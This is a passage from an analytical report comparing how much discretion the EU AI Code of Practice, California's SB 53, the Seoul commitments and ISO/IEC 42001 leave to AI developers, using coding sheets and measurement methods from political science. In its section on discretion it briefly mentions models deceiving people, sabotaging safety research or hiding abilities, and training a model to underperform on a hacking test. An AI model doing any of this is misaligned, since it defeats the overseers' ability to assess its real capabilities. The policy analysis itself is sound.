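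An agreement can be high on obligation, precision or delegation and low on the other two. Article 55 of the AI Act is high on obligation because it binds providers, and high on delegation because the Commission can enforce it, but it is low on precision. The Seoul commitments are low on obligation, and also low on delegation because they give no outside body the power to decide whether a company has met them.

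Obligation and delegation both belong to what the first section called force. Precision is the closest of the three to provider discretion, but the match is loose, because a precise text can still let a company use any safeguard it likes, and a demanding regulator can interpret a vague text in a way that leaves little freedom. The scales also omit demand. SB 53's minor duty to list the languages a model supports would rank high on all three scales because it is binding, quite precise and enforceable by the state.

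The word "delegation" is also ambiguous. It can mean giving officials a say in a decision, as New York does with the schedule for internal-use reports, or leaving the decision to the company, as California does. Only the second increases provider discretion.

### The Epstein and O'Halloran index

The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran set out a numerical measure in 1999, to study how much authority the US Congress gives to the executive branch. They counted the provisions of a law that delegate authority to the executive, and then made a deduction for the constraints that the law attaches. Their formula is:

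- discretion = r − c
- r = provisions that delegate ÷ all provisions
- c = r × (kinds of constraint present ÷ kinds of constraint possible)

They looked for 14 kinds of constraint, including time limits, spending limits, reporting requirements, public hearings and appeals procedures. If a law has 100 provisions, 60 of which delegate authority, and contains seven of the 14 constraints, then r is 0.6, c is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and discretion is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. The scale runs from 0, where the executive has no discretion, to 1, where every provision delegates authority and the law has none of the constraints.

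The last line multiplies the share of constraints by the share of provisions that delegate before subtracting, because constraints on delegated authority matter only as far as the law has delegated any. Subtracting the share of constraints directly would give 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the averages show that this method is wrong. Across 257 important US laws from 1947 to 1992, the average law delegated in 28 percent of its provisions and contained 31 percent of the possible constraints. Direct subtraction would make average discretion negative, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran report 18 percent.

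The results at the two ends of the scale are plausible. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 has 71 major provisions and scores 0, because Congress likes to write tax law itself. A 1969 law on military conscription scores 1.

Applied unchanged to AI safety rules, however, the index would often give the wrong impression of how much freedom regulated organizations have. Epstein and O'Halloran count an exemption as a constraint because an agency can't regulate what Congress has exempted, but the exemption gives the exempt company more freedom. New York's exemption for academic research would lower state officials' discretion on this index while freeing universities from the act's duties. Conversely, a law that lets an agency order companies to adopt new safeguards increases the agency's discretion and reduces the companies'.

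The discretion score also depends on how the analyst splits the text. If the analyst merged the example's 40 non-delegating provisions into 20 longer ones, the delegating share would rise from 60 of 100 (0.6) to 60 of 80 (0.75). The score would rise from 0.3 to 0.375 without any change in the law.

Another problem is that the index counts each kind of constraint once, however mild or severe. A duty to send Congress a report lowers the index by as much as a duty to get Congress's approval. Franchino (2023), in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, asks whether the share of constraints is a valid measure of what legislators intended, and notes that scholars hardly address the question. This doubt is more telling because Franchino had used the approach in earlier work. Franchino describes one alternative, by Gastinger and Heldt, that separates constraints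 on the whole act of delegation from those tied to a particular provision. That distinction is useful for AI texts, where an audit may cover one duty but not another.

Bolton and Thrower object that the index covers only a small subset of legislation and overlooks key aspects of the laws it does cover. The small sample is a serious problem for studying Congress as a whole, but not for comparing a dozen AI texts. Overlooking parts of a law is a problem in both cases. Epstein and O'Halloran worked from published summaries of each law, and summaries of AI laws have already proved unreliable on deadlines and definitions. A comparison of a dozen AI texts can avoid relying on summaries because there are few enough texts to read in full.

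### The length of a text

Reading hundreds of laws by hand is slow, so other researchers measured their length instead. Huber and Shipan (2002), in *Statutes as Blueprints for Policymaking*, compared a statute to a blueprint. The vaguer it is, the more say officials have in the design, and the more easily they can build something the legislature would dislike. *Measuring Effective Lawmaking* (Lauterbach, 2021) explains that Huber and Shipan used word counts to measure discretion, on the logic that more words mean less discretion. Anyone can repeat the count, and it can be used for laws on any subject.

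Lauterbach also gives a reason to distrust it. A 1,000-word bill that only sets up an advisory group and a study would not constrain the industry it concerned at all, even though every word may be specific.

In the working draft *Leximetrics*, Cooter and Ginsburg (2002) tested how much the length of laws varies when their legal content is roughly the same. They took three EU directives, which each country must write into its own legislation, and counted the words each country used. They adjusted for language using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has 1,272 words in Finnish, 1,741 in English and 1,955 in Dutch. Length still varied greatly between countries. For the directive on works councils (bodies through which multinational companies consult their employees), Norway's legislation had 509 words and Britain's had 20,676.

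Countries that wrote long laws on one subject tended to write long laws on others. The correlation between the length of works council laws and that of immigration laws was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Cooter and Ginsburg take this as evidence that some countries consistently write more specific laws than others. It could equally reflect drafting habits that have little to do with discretion. Few people would conclude from the length of these laws that British companies had forty times less freedom over works councils than Norwegian ones. Cooter and Ginsburg accept that length is an imperfect measure, since a speed limit is both short and specific, and they defend word counts mainly for comparing laws on the same subject.

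Politics also affects the length of laws. *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy* (Huber, Shipan and Pfahler, 2001) examines 1995 and 1996 US state legislation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. It finds that legislatures relied more on detailed statutes when one party controlled both chambers and the other held the governorship, when the legislature was more professional, and when it had no easy way to control agencies by other means. A short law may therefore come from a legislature that trusts the agency, one that lacks the expertise to write more, or one that can intervene later.

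The same caution applies to AI laws. The AI Act's four duties for the most capable models, set out in Article 55, are brief, but the Act also provides for a code of practice and, later, standards. Comparing the lengths of Article 55 and SB 53 would therefore mainly measure where each legislature put the details.

### Counting "shall" and "may"

A more refined method counts only the words that create duties. RegData, a database that Omar Al-Ubaydli and Patrick McLaughlin developed to measure US federal regulation, counts each use of terms such as "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited" as one restriction. This method ignores background text and long definitions, so it should be a better measure than total length, and a computer can apply it to all federal regulations.

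But the count doesn't show whom a restriction falls on. SB 53 puts duties on state offices as well as developers, so counting them all as restrictions on developers would make the law look stricter than it is.

Vannoni, Ash and Morelli (2020), in *Measuring Discretion and Delegation in Legislative Texts*, addressed this problem with a parser, a program that works out the grammar of each sentence. It finds the subject, the main verb and any negation, and then sorts the sentence into one of four types:

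| Type | Example in the study's terms |
|---|---|
| Delegation | "Governor shall act" |
| Constraint | "Governor shall not" |
| Permission | "Governor is allowed to" |
| Entitlement | "Governor shall be considered" |

The parser avoids some mistakes that a simple count would make. For example, "shall not be expected" contains "shall" but imposes no duty.

Vannoni and colleagues compared the program's results with counts that Franchino had made by hand in more than 150 European Community laws. The program found about twice as many delegations as Franchino did, and its counts explained 44 percent of the variation in his. For constraints, its counts explained only 6 percent. Vannoni and colleagues suggest that coding constraints is subjective, so part of the disagreement may come from the human counts. Even so, the program isn't reliable enough to compare constraints in AI laws unless a person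 checks each one.

The labels also need changing before anyone applies them to companies. "The governor shall enforce the regulations" gives the governor power, so it counts as delegation in the study. "The developer shall publish a framework" has the same grammar but imposes a duty on the developer. A program that kept the original labels would classify duties on AI companies as grants of authority to them.

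*Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) examined how the Act expresses duties and permissions, in order to translate it into formal logic so that software might one day help check compliance. It found that "shall" usually marks an obligation and "shall not" a prohibition, while "may" and "is empowered to" mark permissions. It doesn't report how often each appears.

Lawniczak notes that "shall" doesn't always impose a duty. Article 51, for example, provides that a model above the computing threshold "shall be presumed" to have high-impact capabilities. This puts the model in a legal category but doesn't require anyone to do anything. *The Modality and Pragmatics of Shall in the EU Legislative Texts*, a study of EU legislation in general, finds that "shall" is the most prominent modal verb and describes its role as both prescriptive and performative, meaning that it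 can be used to give an order or to create a legal state of affairs.

Other features of the Act are harder to capture by counting words. One example in Lawniczak's analysis is Article 20, which covers high-risk AI systems, a different category from general-purpose models. A provider that believes or has reason to believe that its system breaks the rules must immediately take the necessary steps to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The duty has one "shall", so a word count would record it as one restriction, the same as a flat ban. Yet it applies only after something has gone wrong, depends partly on what the provider believes, and leaves some choice among four remedies.

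Lawniczak groups expressions such as "to the extent to which" and "at a minimum" under "fuzziness", because whether a company has met them can be a matter of degree. A measure of discretion should separate these two, because "to the extent" usually limits a duty, while "at a minimum" sets the least it requires. The first experiments successfully used proof software to reason about some of the Act's obligations, prohibitions and permissions in selected passages. They did not include fuzzy expressions, so the formal approach still has to solve the problem of handling the words that matter most for discretion.

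Broader vocabulary statistics are even further from measuring discretion. Nizza (2025) compared the AI Act with recent US executive orders on AI, using techniques such as TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight if it is frequent in one document but rare in the others. The European text had a high concentration of legal and procedural terms, including "compliance" and "provider". This is a real difference in style and approach, but an executive order mainly instructs government agencies, so much of the contrast would remain even if both governments wanted companies to behave in exactly the same way.

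Four invented clauses about the theft of model weights show how badly length and word counts can go wrong:

| Clause | Words | Restrictive words | What the provider may still choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider shall describe its measures against theft. | 8 | 1 | Any measures, including weak ones |
| The provider shall prevent theft of its weights. | 8 | 1 | How to prevent theft, but not whether to |
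| The provider shall take whatever measures it considers appropriate to prevent theft of its weights. | 15 | 1 | Almost anything |
| The office may order the provider to adopt any measure against theft. | 12 | 0 | Whatever the office has not ordered |

The clauses beginning "shall describe" and "shall prevent" get identical results, though the first requires a document and the second requires security that works. The longest clause is among the weakest, because words that soften a duty also make the clause longer. The clause with no restrictive words could be very strict, depending on the office.

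### Adapting the measures to AI texts

Word searches are still useful for finding provisions. A search for "shall", "must", "may", "reasonable" and "appropriate" gives analysts a list of clauses to read, so they are less likely to miss a duty buried in a definition. Comparing the counts for two versions of a bill can also show where drafters made changes. In both cases a person then reads the clauses, and the count itself isn't evidence of strictness.

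The practice of recording the subject of every duty comes from the parser. Only duties on the provider should count towards what the provider must do. Powers and duties of officials go in a separate column, since officials may use them to tighten the regime later.

The Epstein and O'Halloran formula can still be used in a modified form. The analyst counts the duties whose main content the provider decides, rather than the provisions that delegate to an agency. The analyst then looks for limits on the provider's choice, rather than limits on the agency. Five plausible limits are a minimum standard, a regulator's approval, outside review, a duty to publish the choice and a duty to stick to it.

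These limits have to be counted separately for each duty, as Gastinger and Heldt's distinction suggests. Suppose a text has ten duties and leaves the content of five to the provider. All five limits apply to one of those duties, and none apply to the other four. The original formula would give 0.5 × (1 − 5/5) = 0, which would mean the provider has no discretion. Counting the limits for each duty gives 4/10, or 0.4, which is much more accurate because the text leaves four duties to the provider without limits.

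Even the improved figure gives all five limits the same weight, although a minimum standard rules out some choices while publication only makes them embarrassing. It also measures only discretion, so a text that required very little, in exact terms, would score 0. The figure is best presented with the quoted provisions and a separate judgement of how much the text demands.

The concepts are more useful than the numbers for making those judgements. Kaplow's distinction helps readers ask who gives a vague word its meaning, and Coglianese and Lazer's helps them ask whether the provider must only write a plan, must also carry it out, or must achieve a result. To answer either question, readers have to check the words around the verb as well as the verb itself, and sometimes a definition or an exemption several sections away.

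## Reading the EU Code, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments for discretion

An analyst can compare how much discretion two texts leave by asking the same questions about each provision and quoting the wording that supports each answer. Three duties are good test cases because they appear in some form in the EU Code, SB 53 and the Seoul commitments: deciding before release whether a model's risks are acceptable, using external evaluators, and publishing the safety framework and assessment results. The primary texts are the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

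### Five questions for any provision

| Question | Answer that leaves least discretion | Answer that leaves most discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the required level? | The text or a regulator | The provider, with no minimum |
| Who judges whether the provider has met it? | A regulator or independent body, before release | The provider, without showing anyone its reasons |
| Which qualifiers soften the duty? | None, or words the text defines tightly | Undefined words, or words that refer to the provider's own opinion |
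| Which exemptions apply? | None, or ones that outsiders can check | Ones that depend on the provider's own assessment |
| How easily can the provider change its own undertaking? | Only with someone else's approval | At any time, without notice or reasons |

Who sets the level and who judges whether a provider has met it are separate questions, because texts often give these powers to different parties. For example, a provider may choose its own threshold for dangerous capabilities but then have to persuade a regulator that its model falls below that threshold.

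Qualifiers such as "appropriate" need the closest reading. "The provider shall use appropriate safeguards" leaves the kind of safeguard open, while "the provider shall use safeguards, as appropriate" may leave open whether to use any. The analyst also has to check whether the document defines the qualifier. The EU Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so a signatory can't call a measure appropriate just because it is cheap or customary. SB 53 and the Seoul commitments use the word without defining it, which leaves companies more discretion.

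The Code also defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as the best, so the companies collectively influence that standard. It defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A method developed at a university could therefore raise the level that every signatory has to reach.

It matters whether a company can change an undertaking, because many of these duties bind the company to a document it wrote itself. A strict promise does little to constrain a company that can withdraw it the day before a release.

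SB 53's ordinary deadline for reporting a critical safety incident leaves the developer little discretion. The statute sets it at 15 days without qualification, the developer can't change it, and officials can check the dates. The only alternative is a federal reporting rule that the state has accepted as equivalent or stricter. The remaining discretion is in interpreting what counts as "discovering" the incident, which starts the 15 days.

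### Deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable

Under the EU Code, the signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk into its framework. For each of the four named risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, it may use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The signatory then compares the model with these criteria, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities or users who get around safeguards. It "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model "as necessary", add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

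None of these steps sets how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories could both complete every step even if one accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model helps someone carry out a mass-casualty attack and the other accepted at most 1 in 100,000. Regulators may not see figures like these, because the Code allows risk estimates in words, such as "moderate" or "critical".

The main limit on the signatory is that it must defend its choice to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Before release, it must write a Model Report that gives a "detailed justification" for why the risks are acceptable and describes the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory normally has to give the AI Office an unredacted copy by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in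 good faith, the signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version with the justification without delay. The Code does not require the signatory to wait for a reply.

SB 53 requires less. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it "approaches" defining thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, applying mitigations, and reviewing both "as part of the decision to deploy". The thresholds identify models that might be dangerous, but the statute doesn't require the company to name a level of risk at which it would stop. A framework could let the chief executive decide by weighing the benefits against the remaining risk, and the company would comply as long as the chief executive did so. A company that instead writes that it will not release a model above a certain threshold is bound by that promise.

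SB 53, however, covers some internal use that the Code may miss. It requires a developer's framework to also address the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but does not define "extensively". In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos points out that the Code does not cover models a company trains and uses only for its own research, because the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

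Like the Code, the Seoul commitments have a stop rule. Each company sets thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It should explain how it chose the thresholds, give examples of intolerable situations, and take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it can't keep the risks below the thresholds. But the company assesses the remaining risk itself, and the commitments don't require it to send anyone a justification for each release.

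### Using external evaluators

The Code requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test a model in addition to their own staff. It defines independent evaluators as those who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and whose conclusions the signatory does not control. Evaluators also need expertise in the particular risk and experience testing models. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days in most cases. The signatory includes any available evaluator reports in the Model Report, as far as confidentiality allows.

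The signatory picks the evaluator but has to explain the choice to the AI Office. The definition of independence would presumably exclude a small firm that earns most of its income from one AI company, but it gives no figure for what share is too much. An ordinary fee probably doesn't make an evaluator dependent.

A signatory can skip external evaluation in two situations. The first is when it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exemption leaves the signatory fairly little discretion, because an official can check whether a public call took place. The second is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, and it depends much more on the signatory's judgement.

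SB 53 doesn't require external evaluation. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "using third parties to assess" catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its mitigations. The transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The statute doesn't set qualifications for these evaluators or define independence.

Legislators added a third-party duty to the bill in July 2025 and later removed it. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes it as a yearly audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The duty would have gone further than the final law, but like the Illinois audits, it would not have been a substitute for the Code's model testing.

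Under the Seoul commitments, risk assessments should consider the results of internal and external evaluations "as appropriate". Companies also agree to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. A company that used no outside evaluators would meet this commitment if it said so.

### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

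To use this exemption, a signatory first chooses a reference model. That model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have passed the Code's full risk assessment and had its Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The signatory must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and the Code assumes that it does for its own models. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

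The signatory then compares the new model with the reference. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way for that risk to come about.
- The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

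Because the test applies to one risk at a time, a model could need external evaluators for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. The signatory has to set out its reasoning in the Model Report.

In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explains the purpose using Anthropic's three sizes of model. If the company releases Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together and can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the smaller two and concentrate its testing on Opus, which is a sensible use of evaluators' time.

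But the exemption removes a lot of outside scrutiny. For a qualifying model, the signatory doesn't have to get an external evaluation before release, give external evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of the Model Report. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the signatory can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. The signatory must still decide whether the risks are acceptable and report to the AI Office before release.

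The wording has two weak points. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think it unsafe. A signatory may also disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that don't materially increase the risk. Suppose five successive models each score two points higher than the last on a test of hacking ability. If each can serve as the reference for the next, the fifth will score ten points above the original without an external evaluator having tested any of the five. The Code may prevent this, since a newer reference must have completed the "full" process and an exempt model has skipped part of it, but the text is ambiguous.

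A reference model can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference or do the work it skipped. The later model can apparently stay on sale during that time, unless the same evidence also undermines the case that the later model is safe.

### Publishing the framework and the results

SB 53 leaves developers the least discretion of the three over what they publish. A large developer must "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. By the time it deploys a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the steps it took to follow the framework. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why,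 as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

Companies still have some discretion. The summaries cover assessments "conducted pursuant to" the company's own framework, so the framework determines how much there is to summarise. A "substantially modified version" of an existing model also needs a new report, but the company decides when a model has changed that much and must explain in its framework how it does so. A company that keeps improving a model under the same name therefore has a large say in when its next report is due.

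Under the Code, a signatory gives the AI Office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally. It has to publish a summary of the framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards. If all its models are similarly safe or safer, it doesn't have to publish a summary at all. CSET criticised this arrangement for significantly reducing public scrutiny of providers' practices.

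In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement them, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Each company judges for itself whether the harm would be disproportionate. Each also undertook to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, held in France in February 2025, and this deadline was the firmest part of the promise.

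### Where each regime puts the discretion

Under California's SB 53, a company has discretion mainly when it drafts its framework. It decides what the framework promises and is then legally required to follow it. The EU Code prescribes the steps of a risk assessment and much of what the documents must contain, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them to the AI Office.

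The law firm Freshfields calls the EU regime "highly prescriptive" and California's framework "higher-level", which is accurate for procedure and paperwork. But the Code leaves the acceptable level of risk as open as SB 53 does. Unlike SB 53, it requires developers to have criteria for acceptable risk, to make them measurable for the main risks, and to stop when the model fails them.

The EU and California regimes both grew out of safety frameworks that companies had already written. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes these frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, RAISE and the EU AI Act. In its findings, the California Legislature credits the major developers with making frameworks an industry best practice but complains that not all of them report consistently. SB 53 made that practice a legal duty but did not standardise most of the frameworks' contents.

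A dispute in February 2026 showed how this works when the company's own wording is unclear. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its framework, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of omitting safeguards the framework required at that level. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

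OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safety report released with the model was meant to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

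OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met it. It relied on stand-in tests for that judgment because it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Under SB 53, the attorney general could sue and a court could reject OpenAI's interpretation. The act excuses a misleading statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but it doesn't excuse breaking the framework itself. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders couldn't tell whether anyone with legal authority was examining the question.

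SB 53 may also give companies a reason to write vaguely, because they could be fined for breaking precise promises. The dispute is consistent with that worry but doesn't show that any company has made its framework vaguer for this reason. The Code limits vagueness by requiring measurable tiers, although a company can still set a tier too high.

Public disclosure is one clear advantage of the Californian approach. The Midas Project could make its complaint because the framework and the report on the model were public. Under the Code, the AI Office would have had fuller documents, but The Midas Project might have had only a summary, or nothing.

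### Arguments for and against discretion

Critics argue that outsiders can't rely on a commitment that the provider words, interprets and amends. The Codex dispute supports their concern about interpretation. Most of the evidence about amendment comes from voluntary policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain red lines. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented the finding as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement, but the article isn't separate evidence because it relies on the same index.

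Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best documented case. GovAI explains that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Firstpost reported that the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

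The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five between February and July 2026. This shows how easily a company can revise its own policy, but the number of versions doesn't show whether the policy became weaker. The July 2026 version provides for regular risk reports and external review. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, so its history is only indirect evidence of how companies will treat legally enforced frameworks.

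The timing of a change can reveal more than the number of changes. Campos writes that Anthropic removed insider threats from one of its security standards about ten days before releasing Claude Opus 4. The company said it had changed its view of the risk. Campos suspected it had also found the standard harder to meet than expected, but this is a guess about motive. The Code would not have allowed the same change, because its minimum for security covers insider threats.

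Defenders of discretion reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good fixed limits. Papadatos compares AI with aviation, where the US regulator tolerates fewer than one catastrophic accident in a billion hours of flight. Aviation's long records of flights and failures make it possible to estimate such a number, but AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes. Papadatos thinks regulators would struggle to define thresholds for all risks while AI risk management is at such an early stage. But he also wants later rules to set explicit limits, so his argument in AI Frontiers supports discretion only for now.

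The Codex dispute also supports this side. If a law had set a numerical limit on long-range autonomy, OpenAI would, by its own account, have had no definitive way to tell whether the model exceeded it.

Campos adds that a fixed measure is easier to game. If a model had to score below 50 percent on a particular test of hacking skill, a company could train it to do badly on that test without reducing the skill. In the Code, each detailed measure serves a broader commitment to keep risk acceptable, so passing one test isn't enough. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods also becomes more demanding as research improves, without an amendment to the text.

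These arguments are plausible, but there is little evidence yet of how such designs work in practice. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties behind the Code only since August 2026. Campos reports that company representatives gave the Code much higher priority than the Seoul commitments. Both texts let companies set their own thresholds, so the difference probably comes from the law behind the Code and does little to show that flexibility works. Papadatos gave feedback on the Code's drafts and thanks Campos for comments on his article, so the two defenders aren't fully independent of each other or of the Code.

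The two sides are partly answering different questions on the coding sheet. Immature science is a good reason to let providers set the threshold, but a much weaker reason to let them be the only judges of whether they have met it or to let them change it shortly before a release. A text could let providers set the threshold and still freeze it for three months before each release.

### The completed coding sheet

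The table gives the answers for all three duties but leaves out one exception that applies throughout SB 53. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

| Duty and text | Who sets the level | Who judges | Main qualifiers | Exemptions | Changing the undertaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk: EU Code | Provider, with measurable tiers for four risks | Provider, with reasons to the AI Office | "Appropriate" (defined); "as necessary" | Models never placed on the EU market | Allowed, with reasons to the AI Office |
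| Acceptable risk: SB 53 | Provider | Provider, but the state can enforce what the framework promises | "Approaches"; "extensively" | Risks from lawful federal activity | Allowed, with public reasons within 30 days |
| Acceptable risk: Seoul | Provider, with outside input | Provider | "Adequately"; "as appropriate" | None | Allowed, with public reasons |
| External evaluators: EU Code | Text requires them | Provider, with reports or reasons to the AI Office | "Adequately qualified" (criteria given) | Similarly safe or safer models; failed search | Provider can't remove the duty |
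| External evaluators: SB 53 | Provider | Provider, but the state can enforce what the framework promises | "Approaches"; "extent to which" | None needed | Allowed, with public reasons within 30 days |
| External evaluators: Seoul | Provider | Provider | "As appropriate"; "if at all" | None needed | Allowed, with public reasons |
| Publication: EU Code | Text, but only for a summary | Provider at first | "If and insofar as necessary" | Similarly safe or safer models; sensitive material | Provider can't remove the duty |
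| Publication: SB 53 | Text | The state, largely from public documents | "Substantially modified" | Redactions, normally explained | Provider can't remove the duty, but sets the test for modified models |
| Publication: Seoul | Text sets a general aim | Provider | "Disproportionate" | Added risk; commercial sensitivity | Allowed, with public reasons |

Several cells are open to dispute. For example, the table lists the provider first as the judge of acceptable risk under the Code because the provider can release a model before the AI Office has responded. An analyst could instead name the AI Office, since it receives the provider's justification and the Commission can enforce the AI Act. The table's answer should change if the AI Office begins to reject justifications and companies change their plans as a result.

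The Code's cell on changing acceptance criteria conflicts with CSET's reading. CSET argues that defining the criteria in advance prevents companies from adjusting their risk tolerance before a deployment decision. The Code requires a company to approve its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, but it doesn't clearly apply that limit to updates. It allows updates "as appropriate" if the company records how and why it made them and keeps the framework state-of-the-art. A late change would therefore be visible to the AI Office and hard to justify, but the text doesn't rule it out.

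SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, but doesn't specify whether the new version applies before it is published. A company might argue that it applies as soon as it is adopted, which would let the company release a model under rules nobody outside the company has seen. The attorney general could answer that the published version binds the company until it publishes another. The table records only what the statute clearly allows.

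The Seoul commitments provide that companies' "approaches" to meeting the agreed outcomes "may evolve", with public updates giving reasons. On a narrow reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds but must keep the pledge to withhold a model when it can't do so. On a broader reading, it could also drop the pledge if it publicly explained why. The broader reading is closer to the wording, because the clause describes all eight numbered paragraphs as approaches, including the one that contains the pledge.

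The table treats the use of third parties under SB 53 as the provider's choice, because the transparency report must state only the "extent" of their involvement, which can be zero, and because the legislature considered mandatory audits and left them out. The phrase "using third parties" could still be read as a requirement, since a company that never uses them arguably can't describe how it approaches using them.

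The Seoul entry on external evaluators could be stricter, because the companies affirm more than the "as appropriate" clause. They also affirm a commitment to current best practices, including "internal and external red-teaming" (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) for severe and novel threats, and that wording has no qualifier of its own. But it doesn't specify how independent the outside testers must be or whether they must test every model, so a company could satisfy it with a single contractor and still decide for itself when further outside testing was appropriate.

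AI Frontiers states that companies "must publish summarized versions" of their frameworks and reports under the Code, but omits the condition that publication be necessary. CSET's account includes the condition and is closer to the text. It is harder to determine how often publication is necessary. A signatory could argue that it rarely is, because the AI Office already has the full documents. A critic could reply that outside researchers often find risks that companies and regulators miss, so publication is nearly always necessary to assess risks. The Code doesn't specify who decides, so in practice the signatory makes the first decision.

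## Comparing ISO standards with codes and statutes

ISO standards are hard to compare with codes and statutes because they mostly cover how an organisation makes and records its decisions, and let it choose the content of those decisions. The EU Code and SB 53 also rely on this kind of management-based regulation, but they name the models and harms that the company has to consider.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

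ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, procedures and records through which an organisation runs its AI work. As Dhiman (2026) explains in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, it has the same layout as ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10:

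- Clause 4: the organisation decides which of its activities the management system covers.
- Clause 5: top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- Clause 6: the organisation plans how it will assess and treat risks, and sets objectives.
- Clause 7: it provides the staff, skills and documents that the plan needs.
- Clause 8: it carries out the plan, including the risk assessments.
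- Clause 9: it monitors the results, audits itself and has management review the system.
- Clause 10: it corrects failures and keeps improving the system.

Annex A adds 38 controls, which are measures for reducing risk, grouped under nine objectives that cover subjects such as data, suppliers and the life cycle of an AI system. An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38. It compares the measures it has chosen with the list to check for omissions, then writes a Statement of Applicability that gives its reasons for including or leaving out each control. For instance, a company with no outside suppliers could leave out the supplier controls. An analyst who entered Annex A in a crosswalk as 38 duties would therefore overstate what the standard demands, which is that every organisation consider each control and justify its decision.

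Private certification bodies, not ISO, do the audits, and a separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those bodies, according to the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA. In January 2026 the UK's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

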